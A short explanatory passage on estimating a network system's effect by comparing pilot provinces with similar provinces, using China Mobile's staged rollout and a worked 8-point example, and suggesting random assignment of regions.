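Comparing regions would solve much of this problem. China Mobile, for example, introduced its system in two provinces before the rest of the country. Suppose customer-hours lost had fallen by 20 per cent in those two provinces and by 12 per cent in similar provinces still without the system. The difference of 8 percentage points would be a fair first estimate of the system's effect, provided the pilot provinces hadn't also received newer equipment. An operator still planning its rollout can set up such a comparison with little extra effort by choosing at random which regions get the system first.
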